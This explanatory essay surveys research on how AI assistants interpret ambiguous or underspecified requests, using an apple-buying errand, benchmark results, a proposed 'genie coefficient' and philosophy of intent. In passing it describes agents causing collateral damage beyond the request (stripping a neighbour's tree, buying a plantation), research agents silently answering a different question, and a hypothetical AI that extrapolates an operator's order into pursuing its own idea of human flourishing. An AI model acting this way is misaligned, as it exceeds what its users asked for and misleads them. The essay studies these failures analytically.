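An assistant can sometimes answer each reading of an ambiguous request instead of guessing or asking which one the user meant. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model to list the possible readings and answer each. In one example, a user asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model writes a labeled query for each reading, and the user picks the one they meant.

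The training data needs only a list of acceptable answers to each request. Such lists are fairly cheap to collect, since people who answer an ambiguous question often disagree. The reward depends on whether the request has one acceptable answer or several:

- For an ambiguous request, it is the share of the acceptable answers that the model gave (recall).
- For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that are acceptable (precision).

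Suppose the garden, the corner shop and the supermarket are all acceptable readings of "get me some apples". A model that offers only the two shops scores 2/3 because it leaves out the garden. If the user had said "buy apples at the supermarket", offering both shops would score 1/2 because the corner shop would be wrong. Rewarding recall alone would teach the model to list every reading it could think of, while rewarding precision alone would teach it to give only its safest answer.

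Saparina and Lapata trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way. They compared it with the same model trained to imitate correct answers, and with larger and smaller models that were only prompted to look for several readings. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous requests for which each model found every acceptable answer. The last column shows results on a second database test, which was not used in training.

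| Method | Questions about a passage | Database queries | Unfamiliar databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompt only | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Best large model, prompt only | 50.4 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Small model, trained by imitation | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| Small model, trained with the two rewards | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

Imitation worked fairly well on familiar databases and badly elsewhere. Like other ordinary training, it can also favour guessing. On the passage questions, it taught the model to commit to a single answer, even though the researchers had included extra ambiguous examples to discourage this.

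The new method's weakness is that it finds ambiguity where there is none. On clear questions about a passage, its precision was 40.7%, compared with 70.6% for the model trained by imitation. A user who asks a clear question would often get the right answer alongside one or two to discard. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses this is better than silently choosing a wrong reading. That seems right for a single important question, but the extra answers would be tiresome for someone who asks dozens of questions a day.

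In these tests, a program or a judging model compared the answers with the acceptable ones, and nobody played the user. In a separate check of 172 pairs, each an interpretation and its answer, three people judged whether each pair matched. About nine in ten of their judgements were that it did.

The method suits answers and code, which take little effort to produce twice. An assistant can't sensibly buy apples from both shops and let the user choose afterwards, but it could prepare a basket at each and show the two prices. The user would then choose between the readings with most of the work already done.

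### How current systems behave

The three training studies used small models, which take little compute to experiment on. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open models. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the task the user has in mind.

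The tasks covered shopping, professional work and computer programming. A language model played the user. It was given the full task but began with a vague request and revealed more as the conversation went on. In one case the task was to buy a particular toy excavator, and the user began with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the researchers showed the assistant 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation and asked it to rank them. They counted an answer as correct if the assistant ranked the true task first when it decided to start work. Guessing at random would be right about 7% of the time.

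On average, the models got 22% right in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in programming. All 14 scored between 81% and 88% on fully described shopping tasks, so an inability to shop does not explain their low scores there. Dai and colleagues report that people in the same setting reached 48% and outperformed every model. Averaged over all three kinds of task, the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 38%, though the best model scores in shopping (54%) and programming (61%) were above 48%.

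GPT-5.4 usually started work within about two turns. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, took six to eight turns, but the extra conversation helped very little. It was right 16% of the time in shopping, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4, and both were right about 25% of the time in programming. Further training improved the smaller model, but it still performed below the human level.

These scores probably understate what the best systems can do. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible, and developers have since released stronger models. The shopping test was also very strict, because the 14 wrong candidates were the first Amazon results for the same search term. They were often close substitutes for the right one, and a parent who wanted a toy digger might have been happy with several of them.

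Wen and colleagues studied how deep research agents respond to questions that are missing some detail. They first looked at how three junior researchers had reworded their own questions after unsatisfactory answers. The original questions had mostly left out the scope, a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. The team then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests, and checked the results by hand.

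They gave the shortened questions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents could ask questions but would get no reply. Another model sorted the responses by whether they asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response when all three types of detail were missing. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest figure across the three tests.

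| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

The quality of the reports fell sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another model, scored each report on how well it answered the original, complete question, and on one test the scores dropped by 60% to 65%. But for the two agents that cite their sources, the citations supported their claims about as often as before. In one example, the complete question asked about inhaling the drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked every reference in such a report might not notice that it answers a different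 question.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more marks than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may notice mainly large gaps, and those are the questions they are most likely to get wrong. The marks also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see the mistake in the first paragraph and correct it.

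AmbiK, a dataset for household robots that Ivanova and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks. Each pair has an ambiguous instruction and an unambiguous version of it. The dataset groups the ambiguous tasks by whether the missing information concerns the user's preferences, common sense or safety. Each ambiguous task comes with a clarifying question, an answer and a note of what the user intended, so testing doesn't require a live user. The grouping is useful because the right response may differ between groups. Only the user can say which of two teas they would like, but a robot should know without asking whether a plastic bowl can go in a hot oven.

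### How to read the scores

A high rate of asking is easy to achieve and means little by itself. CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions in IN3, the highest rate among the methods shown, but an assistant that asked about everything would reach 100%. The measure of correct decisions is better because it also penalises unnecessary questions:

correct decisions = v × (share of vague requests where it asks) + (1 − v) × (share of clear requests where it proceeds)

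Here v is the proportion of test requests that are vague. If v is 0.8, an assistant that always asks for clarification scores 80% without understanding anything. In a household where only 20 requests in 100 are vague, the same assistant would be right 20% of the time. In AmbiK, which pairs each vague request with a clear one, it would score 50%. Depending on v, a published score of 80% could therefore reflect good judgment about when to ask or just a habit of always asking.

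Even a well-timed question may not get the agent the information it needs. CLEAT asked about more than five-sixths of vague instructions but recovered only about two-thirds of the missing details. Huang and colleagues also tested it on AskMind, a set of questions with missing information. CLEAT resolved every gap before answering 35% of the time, but 48% of its final answers were right, so some of its correct answers must have included a lucky guess.

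Simulated users make clarifying questions seem less of a burden than they are. The patient simulated user in Pranav M R and colleagues' training answered every question, while the people in their study typically answered three in a round and then asked for their picture, even though they were paid. A simulated user also has the full task description, whereas a real person who wants apples may have to check the fridge to find out how many they need, and may give a vague or careless answer instead.

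Simulation can still be useful. Dai and colleagues checked their simulated user in a study with people and found that it revealed its preferences much as people did. Pranav M R and colleagues saw an improvement in simulation and a smaller one with people. The evidence for CLEAT is weaker on this point because the same language model played the user and judged the results, so an agent trained against it may have adapted to that model's particular behavior.

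A harder problem is that the researchers chose the right answer in all these tests. In the shortened research questions, the agent cannot recover what they removed. One question asked about traps made by *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches worms. The shortened version replaced the name with "a fungus", and DR Tulu's report scored 0.25 instead of 0.75 because it discussed several kinds. A person who really asked about "a fungus" might have been pleased with that report. The low score shows how much information was removed from the question, but does not show that the agent misread it.

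Saparina and Lapata's tests avoid part of this difficulty by accepting several answers to an ambiguous request. But like KnowNo, they treat all acceptable answers as equally good, so a model gets as much credit for finding the garden as for finding the supermarket. A test closer to the apples example would record how much each outcome was worth to the user.

### Measuring a genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan want a "genie coefficient" that would measure both failures they describe, missing the user's point and causing collateral damage. The tests above deal mostly with missing the user's point, so an assistant could rank the right task first out of 15 and still cause damage while doing it, for example by taking a neighbor's apples.

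The measure would also need to separate misreading a request from being bad at the job. One way is to give the same agent each task twice, once in ordinary words and once with everything spelled out, and score both results against what the user meant:

genie coefficient = average of (score with full instructions − score with ordinary wording)

Wen and colleagues compare complete and shortened questions in this way. With the apple scores, an agent that carries out clear orders perfectly and always buys at the corner shop when in doubt would have a coefficient of 10 − 8 = 2. If it asked where to go instead, losing 1 point for the question, its coefficient would be 1. The scoring has to deduct points for questions, because otherwise an agent could reach a perfect zero by asking about everything.

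This formula misses the limits that people forget to mention, because nobody can spell everything out, as Lieber argued, and those limits will be missing from both versions. If the agent robs the neighbour's tree either way, its two scores will be the same. A tester would therefore have to let the agent act in a realistic copy of the world, then inspect everything it had changed, including what it spent, deleted or sent. People who had not seen the agent's choice would need to judge which of those changes the user would have accepted.

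An average can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose an agent handles nearly every coffee order well but buys a plantation once in 10,000 requests. A test with 1,000 requests would miss this about nine times in ten, and a tester would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers could look for such failures by writing requests that invite extreme readings, but the results would no longer show how often users should expect one. Publishing both the typical loss on ordinary requests and the worst outcome that a determined search could find would be more informative.

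Both figures would describe a particular product, not the language model inside it. The same model can do far more harm with a saved credit card than with a £6 spending limit, so a developer who gave it a new tool or a larger budget would have to repeat the tests.

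## When the user had no intention on the point

To check whether an assistant recovered what a user meant, a tester has to know what that was. But someone who types "get me some apples" may never have thought about whether to buy or pick them, and then the assistant has no intention to recover.

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone tells Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have been thinking of excluding dice when giving the order, and clearly expects the answer to be no. The objection is fair even if the speaker never thought about gambling.

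In another of Wittgenstein's examples, someone mentions a broom. If asked whether they meant the broomstick and the brush, they would probably say they hadn't thought of either in particular. But a helper told to bring the broom would fail by bringing only the stick. An instruction can exclude or require things the speaker never thought of, as the dice and the brush show. The assistant therefore can't assume something is allowed just because the user didn't think of it, and has to look for something other than what was going through the user's mind.

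### Three accounts of what to look for

One option is for the assistant to rely on attitudes the user already held but wasn't thinking about. The person who asked for a game presumably already disapproved of teaching children to gamble, and the user who asked for apples would be appalled if the robot stripped the neighbour's tree. Because the user held these attitudes when giving the instruction, the assistant can try to discover them, for example from a year of orders.

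A user's existing attitudes don't cover everything. Suppose the user has just moved into a house with an apple tree and has never had to choose between picking apples and buying them. They are careful with money, which favours picking, but they dislike sour fruit, which favours buying. They may not yet have an attitude about how to weigh the two. They will also have attitudes unrelated to the request, such as a wish to exercise more. The assistant should count only the attitudes that bear on the errand, because acting on all of them would lead it back to suggesting a walk.

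When an assistant can't ask, another natural approach is to estimate what the user would have said. This works well for the dice, since the user would have immediately said no to almost any question about gambling. With the new homeowner, the answer depends on the question. Asked "where should I buy them?", they would say the supermarket. Asked "shall I buy apples or use the ones on your tree?", they would be pleased to remember the tree and say "pick some". If the assistant added that the garden apples might be sour, they would choose the supermarket again. All three answers would be sincere, and since the assistant asked none of these questions, nothing makes any one of them the answer the user "would have given".

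Wittgenstein's remarks on vague concepts help to explain why. He says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around a concept he had used loosely, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. The homeowner who says "pick some" is likewise making a new decision rather than reporting an old one. Asking the user is still worthwhile because it produces a real decision, while imagining the user's answer produces only a guess about a decision that nobody has made.

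The user may not have an answer for the assistant to guess. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who work out what they want during a conversation. A user who knows they want a pet in a picture, but hasn't yet thought of a cat, can't answer "what type of pet?" Someone buying apples might similarly say "I don't know" when asked which variety they want. This differs from "I don't mind", which gives the assistant permission to choose.

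Repairing the account by imagining a better question, one that mentions the tree, the taste, the prices and whatever else matters, would have the assistant estimate what a better-informed user would want. The philosopher Scott Soames rejects this approach for law in *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation*. He holds that the content of a law is roughly what the lawmakers asserted or stipulated in adopting the text, not what they would have stipulated had they known all the relevant facts. That content can also differ from the dictionary meaning of the sentences and from the policy goals behind them. Similarly, if the garden apples have ripened early and the user would have asked for them had they known, it doesn't follow that the user did ask for them.

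Soames's objection doesn't rule out a more modest use of imagined questions. How the user would have answered, knowing only what they knew when they gave the instruction, can be good evidence of what they meant. Adding facts they didn't have replaces the instruction with an improved version of it.

The remaining possibility is to ask what a reasonable hearer would take the words to require. Any sensible adult would know that "show the children a game" doesn't cover gambling, whatever the speaker was thinking. Wittgenstein seems drawn to something like this in the *Brown Book*. A sentence gets part of its sense from its contrast with others the speaker could have used, and he is inclined to say that those contrasts need to exist in the language but not in the speaker's mind.

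A reasonable hearer will often find a range of acceptable actions and no single right one. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a person in a city square points and says "Stand roughly there". The listener can do this without a line on the ground to mark the spot. Similarly, someone asked for "some apples" could bring six or eight.

This account is less reliable for unusual speakers. Sam King, the programmer who wants Claude Code to take him literally, would be badly served by a hearer who knew only how most people talk. We can instead imagine a hearer who knows what the assistant knows about this user, but the more the hearer knows, the closer this comes to a search for the user's existing attitudes.

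| Point left open | Existing attitudes | Answer if asked | Reasonable hearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking apples from the neighbour's tree | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Which shop, for someone who orders from the supermarket every week | Supermarket | Supermarket | Supermarket, if the hearer knows about the orders |
| Picking or buying, for someone new to the house | Not settled | Depends on the question | Either is acceptable |

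The three accounts agree about the easy cases, so an assistant can leave the neighbour's tree alone without choosing among them. They differ over picking and buying because the new homeowner has no view on which to do. The reasonable-hearer account seems the best guide there, since it at least implies that both options comply with the request and that the assistant only has to choose one.

### What happens to the probabilities

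The earlier calculation for "get me some apples" assumed that every user had one of three readings in mind. If the user hadn't thought about it, the 0.57 for the supermarket can't be the probability that they meant the supermarket, but it could be the probability that they would be happiest with apples from there. The assistant could still use the same scores to decide what to do.

One piece of evidence disappears, though. Hearing "get" lowered the probability of picking from 0.2 to 0.09, but that inference works only if the user was choosing between the words with picking in mind. If the idea never occurred to them, "get" reveals nothing, and the probabilities stay at 0.2 for the garden, 0.3 for the corner shop and 0.5 for the supermarket. The expected scores become:

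- Garden: 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.6
- Corner shop: 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.0
- Supermarket: 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.8

The corner shop is still the best choice, but a full answer to "where should I get them?" is now worth 3 points instead of 2, and "should I buy them or pick them?" is worth 2 points instead of 0.86. An assistant will therefore ask too rarely if it treats a word the user typed without thinking as a deliberate choice.

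This probably overstates the change. Someone who loved the garden apples would likely think of the tree, so the user's not having thought of it is some evidence against picking. And the questions are worth this much only if the user can form a preference when asked.

### Interpretation and construction

Lieber distinguished interpretation from construction. Interpretation recovers the meaning the author attached to the words. Construction uses what is in the text to draw conclusions about matters the text does not directly express. Such conclusions are "in the spirit, though not within the letter" of the text.

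Lieber's main example is a will. A British bachelor named Thomas Cumming made a fortune in the United States and left a large sum to "his nephew, Thomas Cumming", in England. By the time he made the will, the nephew had died, leaving one child, also called Thomas Cumming. The uncle never learned of the death or the birth. Under interpretation, nobody gets the money, since the man he meant was dead and he can't have meant a child he had never heard of. But the will was still the best guide available, and it showed that he wanted the sum to go to the English branch of the family. Lieber concluded that the child should have it.

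A user might ask for "my usual apples" on the day the supermarket replaces that variety with a new one. The user can't have meant a variety they didn't know existed. The assistant can still infer that the user eats these apples raw, one a day, and pays about £3 a bag. That supports buying the new eating apple, or perhaps another one the user knows, but not cooking apples.

Lieber wanted rules for construction because he thought it was dangerous to go beyond what the author said, but unavoidable, since nobody can foresee every change of circumstances. The reader should first check whether interpretation is enough. If it isn't, the usual method is to reason from the cases the text covers to similar cases it doesn't. A higher principle may also override part of the text, as when a court strikes out an immoral clause and lets the rest of the will stand. For an assistant, the law against theft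 is such a principle, and it keeps the robot out of the neighbour's garden even if the user wouldn't have minded.

The dice example calls for interpretation. The speaker meant to exclude gambling, although he hadn't thought about it, whereas the elder Cumming meant nothing at all about the child. Neither man had considered the point, so an assistant can't tell whether a gap calls for interpretation or construction just by asking whether the user had considered it. It has to ask whether what the user did mean already settles the matter. Lieber admitted that interpretation and construction are sometimes very close, but insisted that they remained distinct, like food and poison.

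The distinction affects how the assistant should describe what it did. "You asked for eating apples, so I didn't buy cooking apples" describes an interpretation. If the assistant chose a new variety, it should say that the choice was its own.

Soames similarly distinguishes two tasks that judges perform. They find out what the law already is, and they give authoritative rulings that partly determine what the law will be from then on, and may change it. A court that awarded the money to the young Cumming could settle the matter by such a ruling because it had the authority. An assistant has no such authority over its user. When it buys apples from the corner shop, its choice doesn't become what the user intended, though the user can adopt it afterwards by saying "yes, always go there".

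### Goals the user has yet to form

In the apples example, some details are open but the purpose is fairly clear. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often bring AI assistants a task whose purpose they haven't worked out. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse sets an enchanted broom to work, falls asleep, and wakes to a flood. In a "Fantasia interaction", the system treats a request as a complete statement of intent and makes decisions that the user hasn't reached yet.

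One example is a user who asks for an essay before deciding what to argue. A typical assistant chooses the structure, tone and content itself and returns a polished draft. Jo and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. The assistant may write the essay before the user knows what they want, which leaves them with more to revise. The user may feel satisfied at first and regret it later. Or the draft may anchor their thinking and keep them from exploring better alternatives.

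Much of the evidence comes from other people's research. Studies of how people use software find that users make vague requests, use the conversation to explore, and have more trouble stating their goals as tasks get larger. Jo and colleagues attribute this partly to a preference for quick results, mistaken ideas about what AI can do, and knowledge that is hard to put into words. They also blame the systems, which tend to agree with users and to produce finished-looking work however little the user has specified, and products that present only an empty text box.

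*Conversations in Space* (2026) reaches a similar view, that people refine their intent as they go. Its support is only partly independent, because both papers rely on some of the same research, including *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a 2023 study of how non-experts write prompts. Findings about prompts and essays may also apply poorly to errands, where people more often know what they want.

Jo and colleagues also tried two existing training methods on scripted cases in writing, mathematics and personal advice. CollabLLM trains a model to collaborate over a whole conversation, and Star-Gate trains one to ask clarifying questions. The researchers gave each model the same request with and without background on the user, and they themselves judged the replies.

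CollabLLM often answered too early. In one case, a user who kept putting off their maths homework asked for advice. Given no background, the model asked what was making them lose focus. When told that the user was a doctoral student with clinical depression, a full schedule and a deadline to graduate, it offered reassurance and a list of productivity techniques. The extra information seems to have made it readier to answer, although it was still unclear whether the cause was exhaustion, anxiety or confusion about the work.

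Star-Gate had the opposite problem. When a user asked it to improve a paragraph about a girl practising football, it asked about the user's interests and social life. The task was already clear, and the question did not help with it.

These cases show that both failures can happen, and that teaching a model to ask questions doesn't necessarily teach it to ask useful ones. They don't show how common the failures are, because the researchers wrote the requests, invented the users and decided what the ideal reply was, and no real user said whether the replies helped.

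The criticism of training methods is stronger because it depends on how those methods work. Jo and colleagues point out that most of them assume the user already has a stable intent that the assistant must extract. The training that Pranav M R and colleagues designed fits this pattern, because its simulated user has the full description from the start and never needs help forming it.

For future training and testing, Jo and colleagues propose a measure of premature execution:

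premature execution = sum over turns of e × (1 − c) × B

One proposed measure is e(1 − c)B, where e is how firmly the assistant commits to a course of action, from 0 to 1, c is how clear the user is about what they want, and B is how much work it would take to revise the result. Suppose a user types "sort out some food for Saturday", and c is 0.2. Ordering a meal for twelve, with e at 1 and B at 10, would score 8. Suggesting three menus, with e at 0.1 and B at 1, would score 0.08. In practice, c would be hard to estimate from a short message.

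*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a survey of tools that create things together with a user, distinguishes three situations. Users with no settled target benefit from seeing candidates, those with a broad target benefit from having it broken down into choices, and those with a settled target mainly need the system to confirm or correct its understanding. "Something for Saturday", "some apples" and "my usual apples" are rough examples of the three, in that order. The survey found that designers usually assume the user already has an outcome in mind, and build systems to work out how to express it.

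*DiscoverLLM* suggests how candidates can help when a question can't. In its model, the user can adopt a new idea if the assistant mentions that specific idea or shows an example of it. A user who couldn't answer "what type of pet?" might see a picture of a cat and say "yes, a cat".

One objection to helping users reflect is that many people want less to think about. Jo and colleagues acknowledge this tension, and accept that such help can become paternalistic. For most errands the objection seems right. A user who has no view on which shop to use is happy for someone else to decide, so they haven't lost a chance to develop a view. Jo and colleagues' argument applies better to decisions that people would want to have made themselves, such as what to say in a wedding speech or whether to leave a job, and to costly purchases, where acting on a half-formed wish could do irreversible harm.

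### Whether filling gaps leads to the user's values

If users leave so much undecided, an assistant that fills the gaps well may need to know a great deal about what they value. Joe Rogero takes this thought to its conclusion in "Intent alignment seems incoherent" (October 2025). He considers an AI that is supposed to do what its developers intend, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Every instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the AI must either use its own judgement or ask.
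2. If it uses its own judgement, it has to answer questions such as "how far?" and "at what cost?" in ways its developers would endorse.
3. If it asks, the reply will be ambiguous too, and it must judge when to stop asking.
4. Instructions conflict. "Summarise this" pulls against "leave out nothing important", and the AI must foresee how the developers would make such trade-offs in situations they have never faced, or recognise those situations and ask.
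5. It must refuse orders that would be disastrous by the developers' own values, which means distinguishing what they want at the moment from what they would endorse on reflection.

Rogero concludes that an AI that did all this well would be close to carrying out its developers' extrapolated volition, the top level of Yudkowsky's scale, and that an AI that stopped short would sooner or later do something its developers didn't want. He presents this as a confusion he would like someone to clear up. He is thinking of systems that can do AI research better than the best humans.

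Herd replied that he agrees about long-term intent, because people don't have much of it. The exception would be to follow intent only where someone has formed it. He uses "intent alignment" more narrowly, to mean following a particular person's instructions as they were meant at the time, and he thinks that is coherent, though not free of problems.

This answers part of the argument. The user who asks for apples meant something, and an assistant can act on it without a theory of the user's life. Herd can also reject the fifth step, since his assistant does not have to protect people from orders they understand and mean. Rogero anticipates this and objects that there is no sharp line between an AI that protects people from such orders and one that doesn't.

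But "only where it exists" leaves out the points on which the user had no intent. For those, Herd's design relies on checking with the user, which works when the user is available, because a question can prompt them to decide. The assistant only needs to recognize that the choice might matter enough to raise, not know how the user would weigh money against taste. That requires much less knowledge, but the assistant still needs some idea of what people care about.

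Another critic of Herd's design argued that no objective line separates understanding a request from extrapolating someone's values. In his example, an operator excitedly orders a new AI to distribute a cure for ageing, picturing helicopters spraying it. The AI could use helicopters, switch to aeroplanes because they are more efficient, or warn that other governments may react rashly. If it kept reasoning this way, it might decide that the operator really wants human flourishing and pursue that instead.

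The steps shade into one another, but that alone doesn't make the early ones unusable. The instruction "Stand roughly there" has no exact boundary either, yet someone who walks to the next street has still disobeyed it. Wittgenstein also described a case where vagueness does defeat an attempt to draw a sharp picture that matches a blurred one. A blurred red rectangle can be matched with a sharp one, even if several would do. But if all the colours merge, a circle or a heart would match as well as a rectangle, and "anything—and nothing—is right". He thought that people who look for exact definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in this position.

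That suggests each side is right about different gaps. Habit, ordinary practice and the evident purpose of the errand settle the shop, the number of apples and the neighbour's tree, so Rogero's argument has little force there. It has more force where the user's values conflict, no custom applies and nobody can be asked. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly argues that intentions are not enough, because AI agents will need to make sound decisions by default in unforeseen situations where the operator has no well-formed intentions.

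Suppose the user tells the assistant to look after their mother's shopping, then goes into hospital for an operation. The mother asks for six apple pies, which her doctor has told her to avoid. The user never considered this, and there are no past orders to go by. The assistant can wait until the user wakes up, and for a day or two it probably should. But if the user is unconscious for a month, waiting means putting the mother's health ahead of her wishes, and nothing the user said or meant supports that over ordering the pies.

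## When intent depends on what the assistant is expected to do

The previous sections treated the user's meaning as independent of the assistant's habits, but those habits can affect it once people get used to the assistant. Someone who has typed "get me some apples" twenty times knows which shop the apples will come from. That knowledge can change the user's wording, because nobody needs to name a shop that the assistant will choose anyway. It can also change what the user intends, because people plan around what they expect to happen.

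### Wording that fits the assistant

In February the tree is bare, so every user wants apples bought. Of all users, 62.5% want the supermarket and 37.5% want the corner shop. As before, using the shop the user wanted scores 10. Using the corner shop when the user wanted the supermarket scores 8, and the reverse mistake scores 6. Users can name the shop, which removes all doubt but takes 1 point off the score for the extra effort. The assistant always uses the shop a user names, so its policy only has to cover requests that don't name one.

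If users never name a shop, the assistant should go to the corner shop:

- Corner shop: 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 8 = 8.75
- Supermarket: 0.375 × 6 + 0.625 × 10 = 8.5

Now suppose users know the policy and name a shop whenever doing so raises their score. If the bare request means the supermarket, users who want the supermarket make the bare request and score 10, while those who want the corner shop name it and score 9 instead of 6. If the bare request means the corner shop, users who want the supermarket name it and score 9 instead of 8.

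| Where the bare request leads | Users never name a shop | Users name a shop when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | 8.75 | 9.375 |
| Supermarket | 8.5 | 9.625 |

The supermarket is now the better policy. With users who don't adapt, the assistant has to guard against the worse mistake, which is sending supermarket apples to someone in a hurry. Users who adapt prevent that mistake themselves, so the assistant helps most by saving the larger group the extra typing. If a share s of users adapt, the supermarket policy scores 8.5 + 1.125s and the corner-shop policy scores 8.75 + 0.625s, so the supermarket is better once more than half of users adapt.

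When users adapt, an unpredictable assistant does worse than either policy. If it sent 40% of bare requests to the supermarket and the rest to the corner shop, a bare request would score 8.8 on average for a supermarket user and 8.4 for a corner-shop user. Both groups would therefore name their shop, and everyone would score 9.

### Two conventions

Each policy is stable once users have adapted to it. If only users who want the supermarket send the bare request, the assistant does best to take it to mean the supermarket, and as long as it does, users have no reason to change their wording. The same is true of the corner shop.

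The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such arrangements in *Convention* (1969). People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, and they would have followed a different one if they had expected others to do so. One of his examples is the signal to Paul Revere, with one lantern in the church tower if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. Two for land and one for sea would have worked just as well, as long as Revere and the man with the lanterns both knew the code.

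One of the two apple conventions is better than the other, but a user can't switch to it alone. Under the corner-shop convention, a supermarket user who stopped naming the shop would score 8 instead of 9. But an assistant can have a separate convention with each user. Sam King, the programmer who says "push it" when he wants his code pushed, wants a convention in which the assistant doesn't push code unless he tells it to.

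This changes how to estimate what a user means, because the chance that someone with a given reading would use certain words depends on the assistant as well as on how people talk. The rational speech acts model leaves out this dependence on the assistant. For example, a user who wants the corner shop never sends the bare request under one convention and always sends it under the other.

Conventions also make unannounced changes harmful. Suppose an update switches the assistant from the supermarket policy to the corner-shop policy without telling users. Supermarket users still send the bare request and now score 8, while corner-shop users still name their shop and score 9. The average falls from 9.625 to 8.375. This is below the 8.75 average under the corner-shop policy when users never adapt, because corner-shop users now lower their scores by naming their shop when they no longer need to.

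Switching to the better convention lowers the average score at first, from 9.375 to 7.875, because corner-shop users get supermarket apples and score 6, while supermarket users still name their shop and score 9. Once everyone has adjusted, each errand gains 0.25 over the old convention, so it takes six errands to make up for the 1.5 lost on each errand during the confusion. A message announcing the change would avoid most of the loss.

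### Whether to assume that users adapt

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) studied the same loop in games where a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* calls a person pedagogic if they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets actions with that in mind. Because the person's best choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how the person chooses, the researchers solve for a pair of strategies that fit each other.

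In their kitchen example, a cook wants soup but can't say so, and the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe learns too little from her waiting and makes the wrong dish. The pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach to show it, and concludes that she wants soup. With four recipes and a fairly reliable cook, the pragmatic pair made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary method. With a very erratic cook, the figures were 29% and 24%.

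Fisac and colleagues calculated these results for simulated cooks who follow their model, so the results show how much adaptation could help, but not whether people adapt this way. Their method can also have more than one solution. If a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, using red for blue and blue for red is as consistent as matching the colors. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on whichever pairing stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In the apples example, the focal point would probably be the supermarket, because most users want it.

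An assistant may not know whether a user is adapting to it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer. In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. When it is allowed, a literal person, who just wants to get there, takes the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects a pedagogic person but watches a literal one take the pavement will conclude too firmly that the grass is forbidden.

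A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one. With U as the payoff that person and robot share, Milli and Dragan prove this ranking for any such game:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it assumes it is working with. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.

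The literal robot has the better worst case in the ranking. But the two mismatched pairs involve different people, so we can't conclude from the ranking that wrongly expecting users to adapt lowers the score more than wrongly expecting them not to. In the apples example, both mistakes lower the score by 0.25. An assistant that wrongly expects adaptation scores 8.5 instead of 8.75, and one that wrongly expects no adaptation scores 9.375 instead of 9.625.

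Milli and Dragan's experimental evidence is a stronger reason for caution. They used data from an earlier study in which 60 people moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Stepping on a coloured tile either was safe or lost the person 2 points, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to theirs. The pedagogic robot did badly with the people who were not teaching, as expected. But it did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

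Part of the reason seems to be that people vary. The literal model better described 30% of the people who had been asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed and the pedagogic robot's fell to 90%, a drop too small to explain the whole result. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's moves better did not help. They show that a model can be better at predicting what people do overall and still be worse at inferring their goals.

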